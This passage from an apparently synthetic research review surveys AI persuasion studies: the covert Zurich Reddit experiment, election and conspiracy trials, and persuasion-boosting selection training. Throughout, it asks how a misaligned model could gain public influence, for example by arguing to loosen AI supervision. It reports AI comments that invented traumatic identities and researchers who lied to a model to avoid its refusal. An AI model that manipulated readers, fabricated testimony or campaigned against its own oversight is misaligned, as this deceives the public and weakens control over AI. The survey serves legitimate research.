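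The single message was still written for one reader, whereas a newsletter essay is written for many. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) come closer to the relevant comparison in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment with 472 people within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Some discussed their view with a model that tried to change it, some all read the same list of known facts, and some chatted with a model about an unrelated topic.

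Compared with the unrelated chat, conversation lowered belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did. The list therefore lowered belief by only about 1.4 and 1.0 points, or 19% and 13% of the conversation's effect.

The list did better on a general question about whether there was a cover-up or conspiracy. Its effect was about half the conversation's in the Trump experiment and a fifth in the Kirk experiment. A standard text may be better at weakening a general suspicion than at refuting the specific story a person believes, although the difference was much smaller in the Kirk experiment.

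Unlike a good essay, a list of facts makes no argument and doesn't anticipate objections, so these percentages probably understate what a skilful public text could do. Even so, they are far below the figure from the large trials on policy, where a static message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. A likely explanation is that people's objections to a policy are more alike than their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. An essay on a carbon tax can address fuel bills, lost jobs and foreign competition, and most opponents will find their own objection among them.

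Most public objections to loosening the supervision of AI are probably also common enough to cover in one essay, so a misaligned model's column on the subject might be almost as persuasive without personal data about its readers. An official or safety researcher with unusual technical objections would be harder to persuade in print, and a private conversation would give the model a much greater advantage with them.

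## The covert experiment on r/changemyview, 2024 to 2025

Every language model trial described so far recruited participants who knew they were in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to see how people respond when they don't know. For four months they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, from accounts that passed as human. They abandoned the study after an outcry and never published a full paper. The main record of the study's design and results is *Can AI Change Your View?*, an unsigned extended abstract.

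### The forum and the delta

Kal Turnbull, a Scottish musician who was then 17, founded r/changemyview in 2013. Someone posts an opinion, explains their reasons and invites other members to argue against it. The poster has to start replying within three hours. Every direct reply to the post must challenge at least one part of the view. The forum had about 3.8 million members when the experiment ended.

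A poster who finds a comment convincing gives its author a "delta", named after the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics. Other people in the discussion can award deltas too. Members regard them as an honour, and the forum shows each member's total beside their name.

A person can give a delta without switching sides, and the delta doesn't measure how far their opinion moved. The Next Web (2019) describes a discussion about obesity and anorexia in which the poster gave a delta for a point that addressed "a small part of what I've been thinking". In the abstract's sample discussion, about higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects, one person gave a delta with thanks for raising factors that they had previously ignored.

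### How the experiment worked

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They first used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search to filter out posts that could not be answered without knowledge of events after 2023. They then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the title and text of the post.
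- **Personalised:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o wrote the comment after extra training on comments that had won deltas before the experiment, so that it would match the forum's style and unwritten rules.

Three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the comments in the generic and personalised conditions. In all three conditions, the system generated sixteen candidate replies to each post, and another model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament until one was left. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

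The researchers then counted how many comments won a delta. They compared this with the success rate of human members' top-level comments, crediting a person with a delta if one appeared anywhere in the discussion their comment started.

| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among active users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
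| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human top-level comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – | – |

Active users had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. Experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. A percentile of 98.7 means that the AI comments had a higher success rate than 98.7% of the users in that group.

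These percentages come from a small number of deltas. The researchers dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478. If the three conditions were equal in size, each had about 159 posts, which is consistent with the widths of the confidence intervals. The generic comments would then have won about 27 deltas, the personalised ones 29 and the community-aligned ones 14, or about 70 in total over four months. At the human rate, the same number of comments would have won about 13.

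The personalised condition's lead over the generic one is therefore about two deltas, far too few to show that the profiles helped. The community-aligned comments did clearly worse than the personalised ones, which is surprising for a model trained on successful comments. Perhaps the training made its arguments more like those of ordinary members. But that condition also used one model while the others used three, so we can't tell from the abstract's figures whether the training caused the difference.

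### Was AI three to six times as persuasive?

The researchers concluded that their comments were three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline. The arithmetic is right, since 9.0% and 18.0% are 3.3 and 6.7 times the baseline of 2.7%. But random assignment only makes the three AI conditions comparable with one another. The researchers didn't assign any posts to receive human-written comments under the same conditions, so the comparison with people is observational, and several differences besides persuasive skill could have increased the gap.

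The deleted posts are one of them. The researchers lost 55% of their sample this way, and people who delete a post or abandon a discussion probably give few deltas, so leaving them out raises the success rate. If none of the deleted posts produced a delta, the AI comments won about 70 deltas on 1,061 posts, or 6.6%. That is still above the human baseline, but only about 2.4 times as high. The researchers did not report whether they also removed deleted posts from the baseline. If they did, this objection is much weaker.

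A second set of totals also gives a lower rate. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) reports that the researchers told forum members they had posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas. That is 7.7 deltas per hundred comments, or 2.8 times the human rate. Outside the 478 analysed posts, the rate would have been about 5 per hundred. The larger total presumably includes comments on deleted posts, and it may include early tests or comments that Reddit had hidden, so it cannot replace the abstract's figures. Still, the choice of sample seems to have made a large difference to the rate.

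The quality of the comments also differed for reasons that have little to do with AI. A model chose each AI comment as the best of sixteen drafts, while the human baseline included every top-level comment, however hasty. If thirty people answer a post and the poster gives one delta, their success rate is 3.3%, even if several of them argued well. The comparison is a fair test of what such a system can do, since anyone who deploys a model can generate sixteen drafts, but it is weak evidence about whether a typical AI argument is better than a typical human one.

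Replying quickly might also have helped, because early comments tend to get more of a poster's attention. The researchers say their results held when they adjusted for how soon each comment appeared after the post.

The percentiles are a more demanding comparison, because they leave out people who comment only occasionally. The community-aligned comments succeeded 9.0% of the time, more often than about three quarters of the experts, so an expert near the top quarter succeeded about 9% of the time. The personalised AI comments did about twice as well, though the AI wrote sixteen drafts and the experts presumably didn't. If the sampling problems are not too serious, "twice as successful as a very good human debater" describes the result better than "six times as persuasive as a human".

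Even a perfectly fair comparison of deltas would not show how far people's views moved. Posters award deltas to mark a change of mind, but also as a public courtesy to someone who has taken the trouble to argue. They did not rate their opinions before and after the discussion, so a delta cannot be converted into points on a 0 to 100 scale. The researchers also did not check weeks later whether any of the change had faded.

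Posters on r/changemyview have also asked people to argue with them, so they are probably easier to persuade than someone who comes across the same argument while looking for something else. The researchers defended the test by describing the forum as an ethical place for it, because people there "ask for arguments against views they hold".

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*, criticise the study for not controlling for bots, trolls or the forum's reward system, and suggest that the models may sometimes have persuaded other models. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that the study's comparison with human members assumes those members were not using AI to improve their own arguments. If some were, the true gap between AI and human persuasiveness could be larger than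 the reported one.

On this evidence, the AI comments were probably better at winning deltas than most regular members' comments, but how much better is much less certain.

### Invented identities

The comments won their deltas partly through claims about personal identity and experience. One account, replying to a post about sexual violence against men, claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape. Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. *META*, the post in which the CMV Mod Team (2025) revealed the experiment, also lists accounts posing as a trauma counsellor and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes an account that opposed a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate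 mother, and others that posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans.

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, measured how common such claims were. They had Llama 3.3 70B label 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. It found first-person claims to a social, professional or experiential identity in 42.9% of them, appeals to personal experience in 64.7%, and references to outside sources, such as laws and research reports, in 74.8%. Claims to formal credentials were rare, at 3.9%.

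Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier studies of the forum, which found that most human-written counter-arguments make no claim to authority. Those studies did not use the same discussions, so differences in topic may explain part of the contrast.

Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors, but the category is broad. It covers the supposed rape survivor, and presumably also an account that mentioned working in tech while arguing against leaving politics to an intellectual elite. Even the milder claim supported the account's argument, and the same comment went on to describe invented meetings with construction workers who could explain complex social issues better than most political analysts.

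The models' invented experiences make it hard to tell what the deltas measure. Testimony is a kind of evidence, so someone who opposes paid surrogacy because they think it exploits women has good reason to reconsider if a former surrogate describes the experience as positive. If the surrogate never existed, the reader responded sensibly to false evidence. A high success rate might then mean that the models argued well, or that they made up false testimony that an honest debater could not have used.

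The sixteen-draft tournament may have made this worse, because a judge looking for the most persuasive draft would tend to favour one with a moving personal story, whether or not the story was true. The researchers read every comment before posting it, but they were checking for harm, and they let through the comment from the invented survivor.

A clean test would have included a condition in which the models could not invent a personal history, but this experiment had none. The archive cannot substitute for one because it does not show which condition each comment belonged to.

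A rough calculation still shows how large an effect false identities would need to explain the comments' success alone. If 42.9% of the 478 analysed comments, or about 205, contained an identity claim, and the other 273 did no better than human comments, those 273 would have won about 7 of the 70 deltas. The comments with identity claims would then have won the other 63, a success rate of 31%, more than eleven times that of the rest. That difference seems too large for false identities alone to explain. If an identity claim only doubled the chance of a delta, comments without one would have succeeded about 10% of the time.

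So false identities probably explain some but not all of the advantage. The calculation leaves out invented experiences that did not come with an identity, which were also common. It also doesn't account for human members who lie about themselves, and who will have earned some of the baseline deltas that way.

### The dispute

The university's ethics committee reviewed the study in April 2024, as one of four on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling the forum's members or moderators,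 although the forum bans undisclosed AI content.

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. The moderators filed a formal complaint with the university, objecting that the researchers had experimented on people without consent, used their posting histories to profile them and deceived them with invented identities. They also said that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in the approved plan to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee. They asked for an apology, stronger oversight and a commitment not to publish.

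In the profiling instructions, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it did not need to consider ethics or privacy. They presumably did this to keep the model from refusing.

The researchers argued that secrecy was essential because people may react differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and a real propagandist would not warn them. Earlier studies had taken place in artificial settings, often with paid participants. The researchers also described the intrusion as small, because their accounts posted about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that averages 7,000 (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). They believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks because malicious actors could already use the same models to manipulate elections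 or incite hatred, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

The moderators replied that better methods existed. They pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Alpert and Adams explain that OpenAI recruited testers to evaluate the arguments. This method deceives no one, but it measures only how persuasive an argument seems, so the researchers were right that it could not answer their question. Their claim that only an experiment on unwitting people could answer it is less clearly right, since the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues later tested covert persuasion on people who had at least signed up for research.

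Research ethics allows some studies without prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out the usual conditions. The risks should be no greater than those of daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the intrusion. The researchers must then tell the participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. A study within a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for it, just as a study in a school needs the school's permission.

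By these standards, the strongest objections are that the researchers did not ask the moderators and that they let the models invent traumatic histories. Hurst thinks a model's posing as a trauma counsellor would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk, though she adds that an ethics committee might not have foreseen it. The moderators say they would have refused permission, which would have ended the study on that forum, but a likely refusal does not justify failing to ask.

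Other critics stressed the harm to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking with people, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Members who lose that trust have less reason to take part honestly. A count of individual participants would miss this harm, and nobody measured it.

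The university was at first fairly supportive of the researchers. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the importance of the findings. It also said it had no power to prevent publication.

The moderators publicly disclosed the experiment on 26 April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and said Reddit was preparing formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the university described this decision as voluntary and said its committee would review such studies more strictly in future and consult the communities involved. The researchers later gave a full apology and permanently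 stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

By then the team was receiving dozens of death threats, according to a message one of the researchers sent to Giovanni Spitale, another Zurich scholar and lead author on the GPT-3 tweet study. Spitale opposes experimenting on Reddit users without their knowledge. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that the experiment had left him feeling violated, but that the researchers were probably well-meaning and were right about the challenge AI poses.

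The decision not to publish may discourage similar experiments, as the moderators hoped. It also leaves outsiders without the experimental condition and outcome of each comment, which they would need to settle the questions about deleted posts and false identities.

### What carries over to a named channel

The Zurich accounts posted in public, but each comment answered one person who had just explained an opinion and the reasons for it. The models therefore had the person's own reasons even in the generic condition, and those reasons seemed to matter most in the trials on conspiracy theories. This may be why adding a guessed profile made so little difference. A social media account that replies to people would be closer to this experiment than a newsletter, which has no such statement to answer.

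A model writing under its own name also could not pose as a veteran or a survivor of abuse, though it could still cite laws and research, as three quarters of the Zurich comments did. It would not benefit from readers assuming they were talking with a person. The researchers reported that no member said they suspected the comments were AI-written, so the experiment cannot show how posters would have treated the same arguments from a declared AI. Later studies have tested this directly.

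The experiment provides even less evidence about reach. A delta mostly reflects the opinion of the poster, but other members read these discussions too. They gave the comments more than 20,000 upvotes, about 11 per comment. Nobody knows how many people read the comments without voting, or whether any of them changed their minds. Silent readers like these would be almost the whole audience of a newsletter or column.

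Secrecy also had disadvantages. Reddit's automated filters "shadowbanned" 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within the first two weeks, hiding their comments from everyone else. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. An account openly run by a model would not have to evade such filters and could build a readership over years, which is one reason it might give a model more influence than a set of fake members.

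However, a misaligned model would need working accounts and enough unsupervised internet access to imitate the Zurich accounts, and denying it a newsletter would not take away either.

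## Large trials of 2025 and what makes a model persuasive

Unlike the Zurich experiment, a trial released in May 2025 compared a model with human persuaders working under the same conditions, and it paid the humans for succeeding. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took an online quiz while a partner in a live chat tried to steer their answers. The partner was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

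### Claude against paid persuaders

Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Of the 888 quiz takers, 354 had a human persuader, 354 had Claude and 180 worked alone.

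When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human argued for it. Claude's lead was 7.6 percentage points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). It was 3.5 points when the persuaders argued for right answers and 10.3 points when they argued for wrong ones.

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Honest advice raised this to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. Dishonest advice lowered it to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human. If earnings were proportional to correct answers, Claude's dishonest advice reduced quiz takers' earnings by about twice as much as a human's did. Claude's dishonest advice lowered scores more than its honest advice raised them, but this doesn't show that lies persuade better, because people who already get 70% right have more room to get worse than to improve.

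The human persuaders were online workers, not experts, and they wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70. Some of Claude's lead may come from how much it can write in a short chat. A columnist with a week to write an essay would not be short of time, so the trial probably overstates the advantage a model would have in print. Claude also used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and persuaders who used more of them did better. But Liu and colleagues did not vary the wording at random, so something else may have made those arguments persuasive.

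Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about a point per question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. A newsletter reaches the same readers with every issue, so a model that published falsehoods its readers could recognise might become less persuasive over time.

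A second experiment compared DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, with the human persuaders from the first experiment on the same types of question. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and the human persuaders 59.3% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. DeepSeek did significantly better only when arguing for wrong answers. Whether a model was more persuasive than paid amateurs in early 2025 therefore depended on the model.

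### Where the comparison with people stood

The quiz is one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, who searched for direct comparisons of language models with people up to 22 May 2025. The studies had 17,422 participants and gave 12 estimates. On average, models were more persuasive by 0.02 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0 to 100 scale where answers have an SD of 25, models would be ahead by half a point, with an interval from about one point behind to two points ahead.

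This average combines very different models. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which were already outdated by 2025, account for five of the 12 estimates and 40% of the participants. If older models were 0.10 SD less persuasive than people and newer ones 0.14 SD more persuasive, an equal mix would average 0.02 SD more persuasive than people. That average would hide the improvement and understate how persuasive the newer models are.

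There are signs of such a trend. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in chronological order, the running average rose from slightly below zero to slightly above it. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper likewise describes early systems as no more persuasive than people on average, and some recent ones as approaching or surpassing lay people.

The meta-analysis cannot show that better models caused the rise, because the later studies also used more dialogue. After Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for format and subject, the GPT-3 family appeared more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, but this result is unreliable because they fitted five effects to only 12 estimates. The meta-analysis is good evidence that models and people were about equally persuasive across the experiments available in May 2025, but weak evidence of how persuasive the best model of that time was.

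### Training, prompts and information

The 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with one another, not with human persuaders, to test what makes a model persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns.

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many had feared. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points on the 0 to 100 scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be about the same size. The likely cause of this difference is post-training, in which developers shape how a model responds after it has learned from a large body of text.

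Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to train models specifically for persuasion, in two ways:

- **Imitation:** they trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. This added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.
- **Selection:** they trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction.

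Selection added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two openly available Llama models, a gain of about 32%. The largest gain from post-training was 51%. With selection, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Selection helped the leading commercial models much less, adding about 0.6 points to their 9.8-point effect. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, so choosing among them helped less.

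To choose among newsletter drafts in this way, a model would need a way to predict which draft would persuade readers. Hackenburg and colleagues had tens of thousands of ratings that participants gave before and after a conversation. A newsletter gets opens, replies and cancelled subscriptions, which are better evidence of what people like to read than of what changes their minds.

The trials also compared eight prompts. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible, while others specified techniques such as storytelling or appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective prompt was to present many facts and much evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, were less effective than the basic prompt.

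Prompts that led models to make more fact-checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Differences in the number of these claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness between the trial's conditions. However, the researchers randomized the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a model's tone or the structure of its argument, so the claims themselves may not account for the whole gain. A more direct test is to forbid a model from using facts and measure how persuasive it still is.

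### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran this test during real election campaigns. They randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The table shows how many more people said they would vote for a candidate after talking with a model that supported that candidate than after talking with one that supported the rival.

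| Election | Candidate | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

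Each figure is the gap between the effects of two models arguing for opposite sides, so a single model had a smaller effect. In the United States, talking with a pro-Harris model raised the share of people who intended to vote for Harris by 2.1 points, and talking with a pro-Trump model raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. The American effects may be smaller because most voters had already made up their minds about Trump.

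According to the referees' reports on an earlier draft, published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Americans' preferences between the candidates moved by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than traditional video advertisements usually achieve. About a third of the effect, or up to one point, remained more than a month later. One referee doubted that such a small shift would matter in a prominent national election, where many other messages compete for voters' attention.

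In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the models to avoid facts and evidence. Without facts, the gain in Poilievre's share of the vote fell by about two thirds, from 7.2 to 2.5 percentage points. For Carney and both Polish candidates, withholding facts made no statistically significant difference to the vote, though the Polish trial divided participants among four versions of the model, which made differences harder to detect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found a drop similar to Poilievre's in their work on conspiracy beliefs, where a model that could not use evidence or reasoning had about a third of the usual effect. Facts therefore seem to cause much of the persuasion, at least in some settings.

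The conversations also affected people who already agreed with the model. In the United States, they raised these people's stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, without significantly lowering it among the other candidate's supporters. Most of the gain came from people who had not been certain to vote. In Canada, the effect on people who already agreed was not significant overall. If the American result carries over to print, a newsletter with only sympathetic readers could still gain influence by getting more of them to act.

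According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so disclosing this aim did not prevent persuasion. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study and had the conversation in front of them.

### A conversation against a fixed text

The 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with 200-word messages by the same model, which is their most relevant comparison for newsletters and posts. A message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear difference between the two formats, but with far fewer participants.

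The message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect, even though most adults can read 200 words in about a minute and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. In a hypothetical example, a model offers 1,000 people either a political conversation or a short article. If 50 people accept the conversation and move by 9 points each, the total effect is 450 person-points, compared with 1,800 if 300 people read the article and move by 6 points each.

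A 1,000-word newsletter essay might be more persuasive than the 200-word test messages, because it has room for many more facts. But the estimate of 0.3 points per claim comes from conversations, in which a model can choose facts that answer the person's last objection. A model writing an essay has to guess the objection, and readers can stop after the first paragraph. A 40-word social media post has room for only one or two claims, so each reading would probably have less effect than one of the test messages. Posts would have to reach more people or appear more often to make up the difference.

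The one-month follow-up covered only conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. If the effect of written messages fades at the same rate, an essay that moved its readers by 6.5 points would still have an effect of about 2.3 to 2.7 points a month later. People who argued back may remember the exchange better than people who only read a text, in which case the essay's effect would fade faster.

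### More claims, more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check all 466,769 claims that the models made. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. This version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than its less persuasive predecessor.

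The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training, using the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the trials, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the one on voters, told Science News that lies are not "more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). More likely, a model pushed to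 produce many facts runs out of good ones and adds weaker ones.

This matters for a public channel, where critics can check every sentence. If the errors are only a by-product, a model could remove them from its essays and lose little persuasiveness. That is reassuring about the accuracy of its column, but a misaligned model could still win readers over to the policies it wants without saying anything false.

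### Arguing for false beliefs

False conspiracy theories have far fewer true facts in their favour than most political positions do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether models could promote such theories as well as refute them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model randomly assigned to argue that it was true or that it was false. About nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments were false.

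In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, promotion raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1. With the ordinary GPT-4o, the figures were 11.9 and 12.9. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant for either model. These figures are changes in belief from before the conversation to after it, without a control group for comparison. However, earlier experiments of the same kind had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

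Debunking had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far. Debunking more often led people to abandon a theory, while promotion more often made it seem somewhat more plausible.

Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The effect of promotion fell to 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the restriction. It persuaded people largely by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so checking each sentence separately would reveal few errors. The accurate *Chicago Tribune* article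 about a doctor's death could mislead readers about vaccines in much the same way.

Correction worked well in these trials. After the first experiment's promotion conversations, a second model rebutted the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to well below its starting level. Every participant received this correction at once, along with a warning that the first model might have misled them. Critics can publish a rebuttal to a public essay, unlike a private conversation they never see, but many of the essay's readers would not see the rebuttal.

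### What people pass on

In the fourth experiment, the researchers used newer models with their ordinary safeguards and allowed them to invent evidence. Participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory. The last column counts people who wrote a post supporting the theory and said they would probably share it.

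| Model | Change in belief, in points | Share of claims that were false | Change in people who would post in favour, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so safeguards against this kind of persuasion are possible. The other three models usually complied and had large effects on belief, but none produced a statistically significant increase in posting. By contrast, debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2.

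In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking changed posting about three times as much as promotion did. Costello and colleagues calculate a ratio of 28 across all conversations, but that figure is a misleading measure of how people respond to falsehoods because it includes GPT-5.2's many refusals to promote anything. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation.

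Sharing determines how many people a message reaches beyond its first readers. If each reader of an essay brings in *r* new readers on average, and *r* is below 1, an essay with *N* initial readers eventually reaches *N* / (1 − *r*) people. With 10,000 initial readers, an *r* of 0.5 gives a total of 20,000, while an *r* of 0.1 gives only about 11,100. An essay that convinces people of something they would be embarrassed to repeat may therefore have little influence beyond its initial readers, even if it changes their minds as much as a more respectable essay would.

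The experiment did not measure *r*, and writing a post in one's own words is a greater commitment than forwarding a link. The reluctance may also be specific to conspiracy theories. Someone persuaded that governments regulate AI too strictly holds an ordinary political opinion and can repeat it without embarrassment. A misaligned model that argued for such a position with accurate facts would probably meet much less reluctance than one that spread conspiracy theories.

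## Models against expert persuaders, 2026

Before 2026, most of the people who competed with models in dialogue were online workers with no special skill at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues chose much stronger opponents for four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with human or AI persuaders. Three experiments measured opinions on British policies, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

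### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

The table shows how much further the models moved people than each group of human persuaders did, in points on the 0 to 100 agreement scale.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 people from the recruitment site Prolific | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 lay people who came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
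| Elite debaters | 56 debaters from world championships | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000. Each also held about five practice conversations with real participants, though nobody told them how persuasive they had been. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, received the issues seven days ahead and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners.

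In the first two experiments, the models moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points compared with a neutral chat, and the debaters had roughly two thirds of that effect. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points. Most of their canvassing was presumably spoken, so the experience may not have helped them much in a typed chat.

No individual human did better than the models. Persuaders within a group also differed little from one another, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.7 points. A debater two standard deviations above the average debater would have beaten that average by only 1.4 points, less than a third of the gap between the average debater and the models.

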